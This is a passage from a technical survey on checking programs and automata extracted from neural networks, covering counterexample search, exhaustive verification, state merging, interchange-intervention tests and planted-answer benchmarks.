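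In 1.6 seconds, the search also found "25.net", the string that the email network accepted despite perfect training and test scores. It returned seven counterexamples for this network, none of which random sampling found in 400 seconds. The network was wrong about three of them ("25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net"), and the DFA was wrong about the other four. A counterexample shows only that the two models disagree, so you need to know the correct answer to tell which one is wrong.

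The same experiment failed as an extraction. After 178 seconds, the DFA had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. In a longer 2024 version of the paper, Weiss and colleagues treat a large, complicated DFA for a simple language as a sign that the network did not learn the intended rule.

Weiss and colleagues used classifiers to split regions. Wickramasinghe and colleagues instead use a plane halfway between two conflicting state vectors, which takes less computation. They applied this to 27 LSTM networks, with a limit of ten seconds each. For 25 of them, agreement between the DFA and the network rounded to 1.00 over all strings up to length 15, or length 10 for three-letter alphabets. The search for counterexamples covers strings of the same lengths, and these scores do not cover longer ones.

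One of the two failures involved strings whose fifth symbol from the end is 1. The smallest DFA for this language has 32 states, because it must remember the last five symbols. The network was 99% accurate, but when time ran out, the extracted DFA had 28 states and agreed with the network on only 68% of strings.

### A program that could not answer "seven"

When the set of inputs is small enough, a computer can check all of them. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) did this in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* for models that had scored perfectly on random samples.

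*Transformer Programs*, which Dan Friedman and colleagues introduced in 2023, are transformers restricted so that a program can rewrite them as Python code. Early in training, each component may mix several options, such as different variables to read. Training gradually sharpens the mixtures, and at the end each component keeps only one option. Lee and colleagues evaluated the "soft" network with mixtures, the "hard" network without them and the Python program separately, because their answers sometimes differ.

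In the histogram task, the model replaces each value in a list with the number of times it occurs, so [1, 5, 1, 2] becomes [2, 1, 2, 1]. An answer counts as correct only if every position is right. One program scored 100% on its sampled test set. Lee and colleagues then translated the program and the task into logical constraints and used Z3, a constraint solver, to search for an input that the program gets wrong. Z3 found a list of seven 4s, for which the program returned 6 in every position instead of 7.

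The code showed that the program correctly counts seven 4s but then chooses the highest-scoring label from a list that contains only 1 to 6, so it cannot answer 7. The list comes from the training data, which contained no example with the answer 7. Such examples are rare. With six possible values, only one in 46,656 random lists of length 7 consists of a single repeated value, and Lee and colleagues had requested 20,000 training examples of various lengths.

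This test compared the program with the task. Comparing it with the network would probably not have revealed the error, because the network has the same six labels and must also get this input wrong.

Lee and colleagues then took a second model with the same configuration but a different random seed, and ran it on all 335,922 lists of one to seven values. It was wrong on 42:

| Most frequent value occurs | Number of lists | Wrong answers |
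|---|---|---|
| at most 5 times | 335,700 | 0 |
| 6 times | 216 | 36 |
| 7 times | 6 | 6 |

The missing label explains only the last row, since 6 was among the labels. A random sample would probably have missed all 42 errors. For 1,000 lists drawn uniformly, the probability is

$$\left(1 - \frac{42}{335{,}922}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.88.$$

It takes about 24,000 draws to have a 95% chance of finding at least one counterexample, but a tester who thought to try a list of seven equal values would have found one with a single test.

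To repair the model, Lee and colleagues changed the training data so that 45% of the examples came from a recipe for high counts, most of them lists of a single repeated value. This added the label 7 and more examples of the label 6. They retrained the whole model with five random seeds, and all five hard networks were right on all 335,922 lists. The check does not cover longer lists, and eight equal values would need the label 8, which the new training data also lacked.

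The exhaustive check was run on the hard networks, so it does not directly cover the Python programs. Lee and colleagues traced one program's calculation for seven 4s by hand and got the correct answer.

The same recipe increased the total number of errors on a sorting task. The original sorting program also had a perfect score on sampled lists, but it turned six 3s into [1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3]. Retraining with more high counts fixed all lists of six equal values for every seed, yet the average number of errors on the 19,530 possible lists rose from 11 to 48. Rechecking only the known counterexamples would have missed this increase. After about 30 exploratory runs with various recipes, Lee and colleagues found one model that sorted every list correctly.

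On an addition task, the conversion to code did much more damage. Partway through training, a soft network gave the complete correct answer for 90.50% of examples, while the Python program extracted from the same checkpoint did so for only 14.16% of 5,000 examples. The program was scored only on the digits of the answer, whereas the network also had to produce correct filler symbols in unused positions. The program had the easier test, so the difference in scoring cannot explain the drop. If both scores came from similar examples, the two models must have disagreed on at least 76% of them, so fidelity was at most 24%.

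### From perfect agreement to a refutation

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) tested two short programs meant to describe small circuits inside transformers. One circuit tracks quotation marks and the other counts brackets. Because the circuits were hard to translate into constraints, Somani trained a small network to imitate each one on a limited set of abstract inputs. A solver then searched this set for an input on which the program and the imitation differed.

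Both programs had agreed with every example in their datasets, but Somani had used those same examples to fit or select them. For the bracket program, the solver proved that no counterexample existed in the set. For the quotation program, it found one: an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. The program closed the quotation with a double quotation mark, while the circuit and its imitation used a single one. The program is therefore wrong as a description of the circuit, even though its answer looks correct because the open quotation mark is double. The counterexample rules out the programs that Somani's templates could produce, though a program of another kind might still describe the circuit.

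Somani also searched a model the size of GPT-2, an early language model, for small circuits that would choose the right closing bracket. The first circuit made no mistakes on the 256 prompts used to select it, but got 247 of 256 new prompts right. Somani added the new prompts to the selection set, and the next circuit got 255 of another 256 right. The third was right on all 512 new prompts, but it included all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it simplified very little.

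For quotation marks, Somani changed the model itself, replacing the attention pattern in a selected head with a short program and then training only the weights attached to such programs. The resulting circuit has three connections and provably makes the right choice on 1,280 listed prompts. Running the circuit on those prompts would show the same thing, but the proof also covers infinitely many small disturbances of the circuit's final vector $r$.

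Each candidate symbol $t$ has a score $u_t \cdot r + b_t$. If every number in $r$ shifts by at most $\varepsilon$, the lead of the correct symbol $y$ over another symbol $t$ shrinks by at most

$$\varepsilon \sum_k |u_{y,k} - u_{t,k}|.$$

If the lead is larger than this, no such shift can change the choice. Somani verified this for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ on all 1,280 prompts. The proof covers only this circuit in the modified model. With both program-controlled heads switched off, the full model still chose correctly on 1,256 prompts, so it has other ways of reaching the answer.

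### Proofs for inputs of any size

In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, Hara and Watanabe (2026) prove that some small networks are correct on families and graphs of any size. They first prove that a formula extracted from the network always gives the same answer as the network, and then that the formula is equivalent to the intended rule.

One network decides whether a person has a father, answering "yes" if its final output is at least 0. Hara and Watanabe calculated the range of that output, rounding outwards at each step so that the true value could not fall outside the range. The output lies between −8.4355 and −8.4354 for anyone without a father, and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 for anyone with one. These two ranges cover every person in every family the rules of the task allow, so the network follows the rule "there is someone who is this person's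 father" for all of them.

This works because Hara and Watanabe restrict how their networks can combine information. Of 140 training attempts, 108 produced a network that made no errors on the validation and test data, but the verifier reached no verdict on 12 of these.

Two of the 12 were wrong. Their task was to decide whether a point in a graph has exactly one, or exactly two, outgoing connections. The extracted formulas also required the graph to contain a point that was not red, which is irrelevant to the task. The test graphs had not exposed this error. Hara and Watanabe noticed the condition in the formulas and constructed graphs with only red points, on which both networks failed. Another of the 12 turned out to be correct after a simplification the verifier had not made.

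A separate experiment compared exact checking with a finite test. Ten small networks learned to reverse the direction of every connection in a graph, and any counterexamples were added to the training data. The exact checker accepted eight networks, all correct. A test on eight fixed graphs with four points each accepted all ten, including two that were wrong. Both methods produced eight correct networks, but the finite test did not show which eight were correct.

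### What a proof leaves open

A solver checks a translation of the model, and the translation may contain mistakes. Lee and colleagues guard against false alarms by running the Python program on every proposed counterexample. The reverse error is harder to catch, because if a faulty translation leads the solver to report that no counterexample exists, there is no input to run. One then has to show that the translation is right or try every input directly.

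A proof's arithmetic can also differ from the network's. Hara and Watanabe's proofs assume exact real numbers and Somani's use exact fractions, but the networks run on hardware that rounds. When Somani rearranged part of a model in a way that should not have affected its output, the two versions at first seemed to differ considerably because the number format had few digits. The difference almost disappeared at higher precision. Rounding matters most when two answers have nearly equal scores.

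A proof about an extracted model does not automatically apply to its source network. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) contains proofs that extracted controllers are correct for inputs of any length. The proofs were generated with GPT-6 Astra and checked by the researchers. The paper treats agreement on samples, the correctness of the extracted controller and the correctness of the trained network as separate claims. Extending a proof from the controller to the network requires further assumptions about the network's stability, which finite experiments alone cannot establish.

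Time and memory limit most of these methods to small models and short inputs. With six possible values, each additional position multiplies the number of sequences by six. For a harder version of the histogram task, Z3 took about 100 minutes to check sequences of seven symbols, including a start marker, and had not finished checking sequences of eight after eight hours. Lee and colleagues instead ran the program on all 279,936 sequences of eight and found no errors. Hara and Watanabe stop each extraction after 30 minutes or when it uses 6 gigabytes of memory, so their method can fail to prove that a correct network is correct.

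Even a complete proof that an extracted model matches its source network does not show that the network is right. Wickramasinghe and colleagues trained one network on language 5, and the extracted DFA's rate of agreement with it on strings up to length 15 was perfect to two decimals. But the network was 83% accurate, no better than rejecting every string. The other reported scores imply that it accepted nearly every string in the language and about as many outside it. The four-state DFA reproduced these mistakes, and a proof of equivalence would have shown that it did so at every length.

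## Comparing the extracted states with the network's internal states

Two programs can give the same output for every input and still work differently. "P and (Q or R)" is logically equivalent to "(P and Q) or (P and R)", so comparing outputs can't distinguish a program that uses one formula from a program that uses the other, even with a proof that covers every input. But the first program computes "Q or R" as an intermediate step, while the second computes "P and Q" and "P and R". If a network uses one formula and the extraction returns the other, the only way to discover the mistake is to look inside the network.

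### Turning vectors into states

In a recurrent network, the internal state to compare is the vector of activations after each symbol. These vectors rarely repeat exactly, so most extraction methods group similar ones. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) uses a version of Wang and colleagues' clustering method as a baseline for its own. The baseline sorts the recorded vectors into 20 groups with the k-means algorithm, and each group becomes a state. A state accepts if the network accepts at the majority of the vectors in its group. On each symbol, it leads to the state that the network most often moves to from that group.

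Suppose a group contains 100 vectors. When the network reads a 1, 60 of them lead to group 5 and 40 lead to group 9. The method follows the majority, so it draws an arrow to group 5 and ignores the other 40. As a result, it always returns something that looks like a DFA, whether or not the network has a finite set of states.

### Kolen's argument

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that extraction can produce a finite-state description of a network that has no such states. In automata theory, two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Two of the network's internal vectors can be very close together without meeting this condition.

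Kolen showed this with a network of three units that receives no input. It outputs A if the first unit's value is negative and B otherwise. Kolen started it from 1,000 states inside a ball of radius 0.01. All of them gave A at the start, B after one step and A after ten, but after 17 steps some gave A and others B. By step 50 they had spread across the whole region that the network's states move through. Systems that magnify small differences like this are called sensitive to initial conditions.

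In a simplified version of another of Kolen's examples, the system's internal state is a number between 0 and 1. At each step, the system outputs L if the number is below 0.5 and R otherwise, then doubles the number and drops any whole part. Starting from 0.2, the number goes to 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and back to 0.2, so the system outputs L, L, R, R over and over.

If we group these numbers into two halves, the extracted machine sometimes stays in the lower half (0.2 to 0.4) and sometimes moves from there to the upper half (0.4 to 0.8), so it is not deterministic. If we use quarters, each of the four numbers gets its own group, and the machine moves from the first quarter to the second, the fourth, the third and back to the first. This four-state machine is deterministic and matches the record perfectly however long we watch.

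Starting from 0.21, which is also in the first quarter, the system goes through 0.21, 0.42, 0.84, 0.68, 0.36 and 0.72. The four-state machine predicts a return to the first quarter after four steps, but 0.36 is in the second, and the sixth output is R instead of L. Smaller groups do not help, because doubling stretches every group over two groups of the same size. Whether we use 8 equal groups or 8,000, each has more than one possible successor. The outputs are the binary digits of the starting number, so any two different numbers eventually produce different outputs and are therefore different states under the definition from automata theory.

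Kolen also argued that the choice of groups can change the kind of machine an observer infers. In one example, a dot moves around a circle at a constant speed, and an observer notes at regular intervals whether it is on the right (r) or the left (l). The record consists of runs of r's followed by runs of l's, whose lengths differ by at most one. Across dots of many speeds, the runs can have any length. No DFA can recognise the resulting language, because it would have to count without limit, but a machine with a stack can. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, the record has three runs of nearly equal length, and even a stack is not enough. Part of this complexity comes from pooling the speeds, since a single dot produces at most three different pairs of runs when there are two regions. But the dots move the same way in both cases, so the difference between the two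 languages comes only from the observer's choice of regions.

These examples prove that extraction can mislead, but not that it usually does with trained networks. *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* reports that networks trained only on short strings often classified every test string correctly, at lengths up to 1,000. The paper observes that these networks emulate finite automata. Kolen also accepted that the network's dynamics may not matter to someone who wants only the automaton and will discard the network.

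### Merging states that look alike

Merrill and Tsilivis use state merging, as RPNI and EDSM do, but also require the network's vectors for the merged states to be similar. They start from a tree of recorded strings labelled with the network's answers, and merge two states only if both accept or both reject and the cosine similarity of their vectors is above $1-\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is a tolerance they choose. They then remove redundant states.

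They built each tree from 300 strings of length 10 and tested the automaton on 1,000 other strings of up to 50 symbols. For Tomita's languages 1 to 6, the automaton classified every test string correctly in all five runs. For language 7, its accuracy averaged 99.62%, and three of the five runs produced exactly the right automaton. The k-means baseline did equally well on languages 1 to 6, but on language 7 it returned a single state and scored 57%. A one-state automaton gives every string the same answer, so that score indicates that the test set was fairly balanced.

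As in Kolen's examples, the result depends on how finely the method distinguishes vectors. For language 2 (10 repeated any number of times), Merrill and Tsilivis used the same network and the same tree with three tolerances:

| Tolerance $\kappa$ | Automaton before removing redundant states |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 states, accepts only the empty string |
| 0.4 | 4 states, correct |
| 0.01 | 11 states, correct |

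Testing on new strings rules out the tolerance of 0.5 but cannot distinguish between 0.4 and 0.01, because the automata extracted at those two tolerances both give the right answers and shrink to the same smallest automaton. Learning how many states the network distinguishes would require evidence other than its outputs.

The number of states can also show changes in a network that don't appear in its outputs. Merrill and Tsilivis trained a network on language 6 and extracted automata from it after 2 and after 20 passes through the training data. The network had 100% accuracy on the validation strings both times, but they needed far fewer strings to extract the right automaton from the later version. On languages 1 to 6, the number of states before the final clean-up tended to fall as training continued, with some sharp upward jumps. They suggest that training continues to merge redundant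 states after the outputs are perfect.

### When the vectors are the states

Van Rossem and Saxe tracked this merging by extracting an automaton from their parity network after every pass through the data. They treated each vector as a state, and counted two vectors as the same state if they were closer than 1% of the standard deviation of all the vectors.

Each state takes its answer from the network, so the automaton must agree with the network on the training strings, apart from small errors that the 1% cut-off might introduce. The memorised tree from partway through training agrees with the network just as well.

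Another of their results is less informative than it looks. During training, 103,460 pairs of vectors merged, and in every pair the two strings required the same answers whatever symbols followed. For parity, this means the vector for a string with an even number of 1s never merged with the vector for a string with an odd number. But the trained network answered all the training strings correctly, so it had to give different outputs for even and odd strings. A smooth function can hardly do that if their vectors are almost identical.

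It is more informative that the vectors merged at all, and that they went on merging until every transition led to an existing state. The network could have kept its memorised tree, as some of the other networks did. Van Rossem and Saxe also derived a rough condition for when two strings that need the same future answers will merge:

$$C < N \cdot G^{\,n-m}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples that continue the two strings, $m$ is the length of the shorter string, $n$ is the length of the shortest continuation, and $C$ is an unknown constant. $G$ is the factor by which the untrained network shrinks distances at each step, and it is below 1 when the initial weights are small. If $G = 0.5$ and $n = 0$, the right-hand side is $8N$ for strings of length 3 and $256N$ for strings of length 8, so longer strings should merge more easily. In the experiment, merging began only above a certain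 length, although many of the longer pairs that could have merged did not. The extraction method does not favour long strings, so the theory could have failed this test.

A fixed cut-off could make states appear to merge if all the vectors simply moved closer together. Van Rossem and Saxe checked for this and found that the average distance between vectors grew throughout training. Their state counts for a small transformer are less reliable, because a much larger or smaller cut-off gave either a single state or the maximum number at every stage of training.

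The parity network's performance on long strings answers Kolen's objection in this case. Although the network was trained only on short strings, its error also fell to zero on strings of up to 10,000 symbols. If the small differences inside a merged state had doubled with every symbol, as in the example with 0.2 and 0.21, a difference of 1% of the standard deviation would have grown larger than the standard deviation after seven symbols. The network would then be very unlikely to have stayed correct for thousands more. This test measures task accuracy rather than comparing states, but only the finite automaton, not the memorised tree, predicts the result.

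### Swapping a state between two inputs

Grouping a network's internal state vectors shows what information they carry, but the network may not use it. An intervention test changes part of the internal state and checks whether the output changes as the extracted model predicts.

The test needs two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. The tester runs the network on both, replaces the part of the base run that supposedly holds some variable with the same part of the source run, and lets the network finish. The tester then makes the same swap in the extracted model and compares its answer with the network's.

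One example is the hand-built network from the discussion of transcoders, which decides whether "$a$ differs from $b$, and $c$ differs from $d$". It has two neurons for each pair, and its output is their sum minus 1, or 0 if that is negative.

| Run | $a, b$ | $c, d$ | First-pair neurons | Second-pair neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Source | 1, −1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
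| Base after the swap | 1, 1 | 1, −1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |

A program that checks each pair and then combines the results with "and" also predicts 1 after the swap. Neither input gives 1 on its own, so the match can't come from copying the source's answer. Someone who wrongly believed that the first-pair neurons recorded whether $c$ differs from $d$ would predict 0, and the test would expose the mistake.

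The share of swaps on which the network and the program agree is called interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy. In trained networks a variable is usually spread over many neurons, so testers first have to find it. The usual method, distributed alignment search, rotates both vectors into new coordinates, swaps some of the coordinates and rotates back. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains that training adjusts only the alignment to make the swapped outputs match, while the network and the program stay fixed. The search therefore selects the alignment that does best on the test, much as the error nodes in circuit tracing make up for whatever a transcoder gets wrong. Unlike the error correction, a rotation can still fail, especially on swaps not used in training.

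### A map that fits almost anything

If testers may use any reversible map instead of a rotation, passing the test is much weaker evidence. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a small example with two circuits. Both compute whether "$a$ equals $b$" and "$c$ equals $d$" have the same truth value. One circuit computes the two equalities and then compares them. The other computes "$a$ equals $b$" but also computes the final answer directly from the four inputs, then copies that answer to the output.

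The circuit that copies its answer never computes "$c$ equals $d$" separately. But a map can calculate it from the final answer and whether $a$ equals $b$, because $c$ equals $d$ exactly when those two values are the same. The map can then relabel the final answer as "$c$ equals $d$". In the new coordinates, the two circuits match exactly, even under interventions. A rotation could not do this, because the correct relabelling of the final answer depends on whether $a$ equals $b$.

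Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If the map is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, under fairly mild conditions. One condition is that each layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart. Roughly, this works because a swap usually creates a combination of coordinates that the network never produces by itself, so the map can assign that combination to whichever vector gives the desired answer.

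They also tested how easily such maps can be learned, using a reversible neural network as the map. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm's one internal variable records whether the giver was named first or second. Swap accuracy was 100% for models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and random weights, although an untrained model cannot do the task. On a task about comparing equalities, a small random network reached over 80%, where guessing gives about 50%.

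These scores came from swaps that the search had not used, so an ordinary held-out test did not catch the problem. In the language task, the new test sentences reused names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used separate names for training and testing, they could no longer find an alignment for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the flexible map still reached 100% and a rotation scored fairly high. With the names held out, the test separated the trained model from the untrained one, which serves as the comparison here as it does for probes.

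Another result points to memorisation. For an algorithm whose internal variable is an exact copy of the first input, the flexible map got over 99% of its training swaps right when there were 1,000 of them. When it was trained on 1.28 million, it got no more than 55% right, even on the training swaps.

The other remedy is to restrict the map. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to compute "(P and Q) or (P and R)" in that form, and others to compute "P and (Q or R)", where each letter stands for an equality between two inputs. They then tested both programs on both kinds of network. The scores from the second layer onwards were roughly as follows:

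| Network trained to compute | Map | "(P and Q) or (P and R)" | "P and (Q or R)" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (P and Q) or (P and R) | Rotation | 100% | 75% |
| (P and Q) or (P and R) | Flexible | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| P and (Q or R) | Rotation | 65% | 100% |
| P and (Q or R) | Flexible | 100% | 100% |

When the test used a rotation, it identified the right program in both cases, which no comparison of outputs could have done. It could not identify the right program when it used the flexible map.

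Using only rotations assumes that the network stores each variable along straight directions, but there is evidence that networks store some variables in other ways. A low score may therefore mean either that the program is wrong or that the map is too simple to find the variable. Sutter and colleagues see no principled solution and recommend deciding case by case. Geiger and colleagues connect the problem to an old debate in philosophy about when a physical system carries out a computation, where almost anything counts if the mappings are loose enough. They argue that it is most useful to ask what an explanation predicts and how well it generalises.

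Even a rotation can produce a false match. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model that correctly chooses "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything the model does. Let $g$ be this neuron's value, −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and let $n$ be the activation that controls the verb, with positive values giving "are". A rotation by 45 degrees gives the coordinates $(n+g)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(n-g)/\sqrt{2}$. If we swap the first and keep the second, the base run ends up with

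$$n_{\text{new}} = \frac{n_{\text{source}} + g_{\text{source}} + n_{\text{base}} - g_{\text{base}}}{2}.$$

"Man" and "woman" are both singular, so suppose $n$ is −0.5 for both. With "man" as the base and "woman" as the source, the result is $(-0.5 + 1 - 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.5$, and the model switches from "is" to "are". It looks as if the model makes verbs plural after female subjects, although the gender neuron does not affect its normal behaviour.

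Swaps that should leave the variable unchanged can expose this particular error. With "woman" as both base and source, $n$ stays at −0.5 and the model outputs "is", where the false rule predicts "are". Such swaps cannot expose a false rule that gives the right answers on ordinary inputs. False matches of this kind are not confined to invented neurons. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found them in experiments on subject-verb agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

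## Planted answers, controls and deliberate errors

When a network has learned from real data, nobody knows what a correct extraction would look like, so it is hard to tell a sound extraction method from one that returns a plausible automaton for any network. Researchers can use cases where they know what should happen. They can train a network on data from a process they chose, run the method on a network that has learned nothing, or damage an extracted model on purpose and check whether their test detects the damage.

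### Hiding a known process in the data

In a planted-answer test, one person picks a process, such as an automaton, and trains a network on data generated from it. A second person, who ideally does not know the process, extracts a model from the network, and the two compare this model with the original. The extraction can fail because training determines how the network stores what it learns. In a round trip, the builder instead writes the automaton into the weights, in the places the extraction program is designed to read.

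The training can fail too. If the extracted model differs from the planted process, either the network never learned the process or the extraction misrepresented the network. Telling these apart requires comparing the network with the process and the extracted model with the network. For example, the DFA of Wickramasinghe and colleagues reproduced mistakes made by its network. Comparing the DFA with language 5 alone would have made those mistakes look like extraction errors.

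A match with the planted rule can also mislead. The automaton that Wang and colleagues extracted for language 4 followed the rule on long strings, but the network no longer did. A method biased towards small automata may return the planted one even when the network only approximates it.

The network may also solve the task in a way that differs from the planted answer. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, trained a one-layer transformer on sequences from a hidden Markov model with three states. At each step of such a model, an unobserved state determines the probabilities of the symbol emitted and of the next state. The best way to predict the next symbol is to keep a running estimate of the hidden state from all the symbols so far. The transformer instead relied mostly on about the last six symbols, and a formula that uses only such a window closely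 matched its output weights. An extraction that returned the three-state process would have matched the planted answer but misdescribed the network.

### Four hidden states and fifteen transformers

In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) planted a hidden Markov model with four states and six symbols. X varied how much the symbols reveal about the state but kept the probabilities of moving between states the same. The first state emits its most likely symbol 78% of the time in the easy version, 45% in the medium version and 24% in the hard version. X trained five small transformers on each version and stopped training each one when it came within 0.02 nats per symbol of the best possible predictor, which is given all the true probabilities (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits).

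That threshold is meant to rule out failed learning, but it is too lenient for the hard version. Consider a predictor that ignores the sequence and always gives the symbols' long-run frequencies. It cannot trail the best predictor by more than the information that the hidden state carries about the symbol:

$$\sum_s \pi_s \sum_v E_{sv} \ln \frac{E_{sv}}{m_v} \approx 0.0185 \text{ nats.}$$

Here $\pi_s$ is the share of time spent in state $s$, $E_{sv}$ is the probability that state $s$ emits symbol $v$, and $m_v$ is the overall frequency of $v$. The hard networks were on average 0.0190 nats worse than the best predictor, so they did no better than a predictor that ignores the sequence. They may have learned almost nothing about the planted process, in which case a failed extraction from them is not due to the extraction method.

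X then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's activations, to read out the belief, which is the exact probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. In a separate test, X sorted the activations into four groups with k-means, treated the groups as states and counted how often one followed another. The errors in the table are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which are 0 for a perfect match.

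| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief $R^2$, trained network | 0.925 | 0.849 | 0.777 |
| Belief error, trained network | 0.0291 | 0.0246 | 0.0029 |
| Belief error, untrained network | 0.0319 | 0.0247 | 0.0029 |
| Belief error, last four symbols only | 0.0272 | 0.0114 | 0.0004 |
| Transition error, trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Transition error, untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
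| Transition error, shuffled states | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |

The probe's $R^2$ of 0.925 is not strong evidence that the network learned to track beliefs, because the probe did about as well on transformers with random weights, and as well or better when it had only the last four symbols and no network. Random weights scramble the recent symbols without erasing them, and the probe is trained on the correct beliefs, so it can learn to compute those beliefs from the scrambled symbols. Its accuracy therefore shows that the information is available in the activations, but not that training put it there.

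The results of the transition test are more mixed. A table that assigns every transition a probability of 1/4 would have an error of about 0.37, so the trained network's error of 0.114 in the easy version shows that some structure was recovered. But the untrained network's error was 0.120, and the difference is within the variation between seeds. Training clearly helped only in the medium version, where it reduced the error in all five seeds, by 0.049 on average. In the medium networks, replacing activations with ones from another state also changed the predictions more than replacing them with ones from the same state.

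X added the untrained control for transitions after the main experiment. Without it, the comparison with shuffled states would have made the easy version look like the method's greatest success. X also repeated the experiment with a second set of transition probabilities and found the same decline from easy to hard, but reports only shuffled and random controls for that set. So the evidence that training adds recoverable structure comes from five networks and one planted process.

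A planted answer is a fair standard only if the network could have inferred it from its data. Even a perfect extraction from a perfect network would not return the planted table exactly. In the easy version, the most probable state given the symbols so far is the true one only 55.7% of the time, so any method that assigns a single state to each step will get many steps wrong and mix transitions from different states in its counts.

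The extraction also relied on some knowledge of the true states. X set k-means to find four clusters, the true number of states, and used the true states of some sequences to match clusters to states. This is acceptable in a benchmark but impossible for a network whose process is unknown.

### Transformers built for extraction

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) planted simple algorithms in a network called the Discrete Transformer. By the end of training, each attention head copied a single value from the sequence, and each small module computed a function of two numbers. To extract a program, the researchers checked whether each head always copied the value a fixed distance back, or the largest or smallest recent value. They then searched for a short formula that fit each module.

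The extracted programs had a test accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of the 24 tasks with whole-number answers. The exceptions were bit addition (0.99), balanced parentheses (0.98), division by three (0.67) and a physics task about magnetism (0.02). Zhang and colleagues had left out tasks whose rules their formula search could not express, such as recognising palindromes, and they allowed extra operations such as ReLU for the nonlinear tasks. The method therefore succeeded on 20 of 24 tasks chosen to suit it, with some help from the researchers' knowledge of what sort of answer to expect.

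They also varied the architecture on three tasks and counted how many of three random seeds gave a valid program. The first task adds the last two inputs, the second (called "spring") computes each output from the two before it, and the third checks whether exactly one of the last two symbols is 1. The results for networks with one layer were:

| Heads | Modules | Sum of last two | Spring | Parity of last two |
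|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 or 2 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 3/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| 1 | 1 or 2 | 3/3 | 0/3 | 3/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 0/3 |
| 2 or more | 1 or more | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |

These failures are as informative as the successes, because the obstacle was clearly the network rather than the extraction. A network without heads cannot see the previous symbol, so a correct program extracted from it would have to come from somewhere else. Spring needs two earlier values and therefore two heads. Parity needs multiplication or something like it, which a network without modules cannot do.

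For the magnetism task, it is not clear whether the program matches the network. Zhang and colleagues report each program's average error as a measure of "extraction fidelity", but they appear to compare the program with the correct answers rather than with the network. On the parity task, networks without heads have an error of 0.500, the same as always answering 0.5 when the correct answer is 0 or 1. A program that faithfully copied such a network would have an error near 0 if it were compared with the network. This distinction matters for a program that is right 2% of the time, though hardly for the 20 successful tasks.

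An extracted program can look different from the planted one and still be correct. The planted rule for spring is $y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t$. When Zhang and colleagues hid the last two outputs from the network, they extracted $y_t = -y_{t-3} + x_t + x_{t-1}$ instead. The two rules are equivalent, because applying the planted rule one step earlier gives $y_{t-1} = y_{t-2} - y_{t-3} + x_{t-1}$, and substituting this for $y_{t-1}$ cancels $y_{t-2}$. Comparing the formulas as text would have counted this correct extraction as a failure.

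### Circuits put in place by design

A planted process determines what a network should compute, but not the steps it uses. To test a method meant to find those steps, researchers need a network whose steps they already know. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that builds such networks by turning a human-readable program directly into transformer weights. Researchers can then check whether an interpretability method recovers the program.

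The objection to compiled networks is that they are unlike trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, note that most weights and activations in compiled networks are zero and that each feature is stored separately, whereas trained networks often store several features in overlapping directions. A method may succeed only because the network is so orderly, as with the 0.5 cut-off in the parity round trip. *Tracr* itself describes some limitations as fundamental to compiled models.

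Gupta and colleagues therefore use compiled networks as templates. They assign each part of the template to a part of a new transformer, which they train by gradient descent. During training they swap corresponding activations between inputs in both networks and penalise the new one if its output differs from the template's. An earlier form of this training let the unassigned parts contribute to the computation, so the known circuit was incomplete. The stricter version also swaps activations in the unassigned parts and penalises any effect on the output.

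The resulting benchmark has 86 small transformers. The main 16 passed all swap tests on their validation data, and their weights are distributed much like those of ordinary trained networks. Gupta and colleagues used them to compare methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, which relies on gradients. Earlier comparisons had found little difference between the two.

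That ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues made the networks. They trained the networks until every swap test was passed, which may be why the gradients were very small. Small gradients put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. The planted circuits may also be incomplete. Parts outside the circuit affected the output when the researchers set activations to zero instead of swapping them, although this method is widely considered unreliable. The networks are tiny, and each performs a single task. Gupta and colleagues suggest treating the benchmark as a minimum requirement, because a method that fails on these networks is unlikely to work on large language models.

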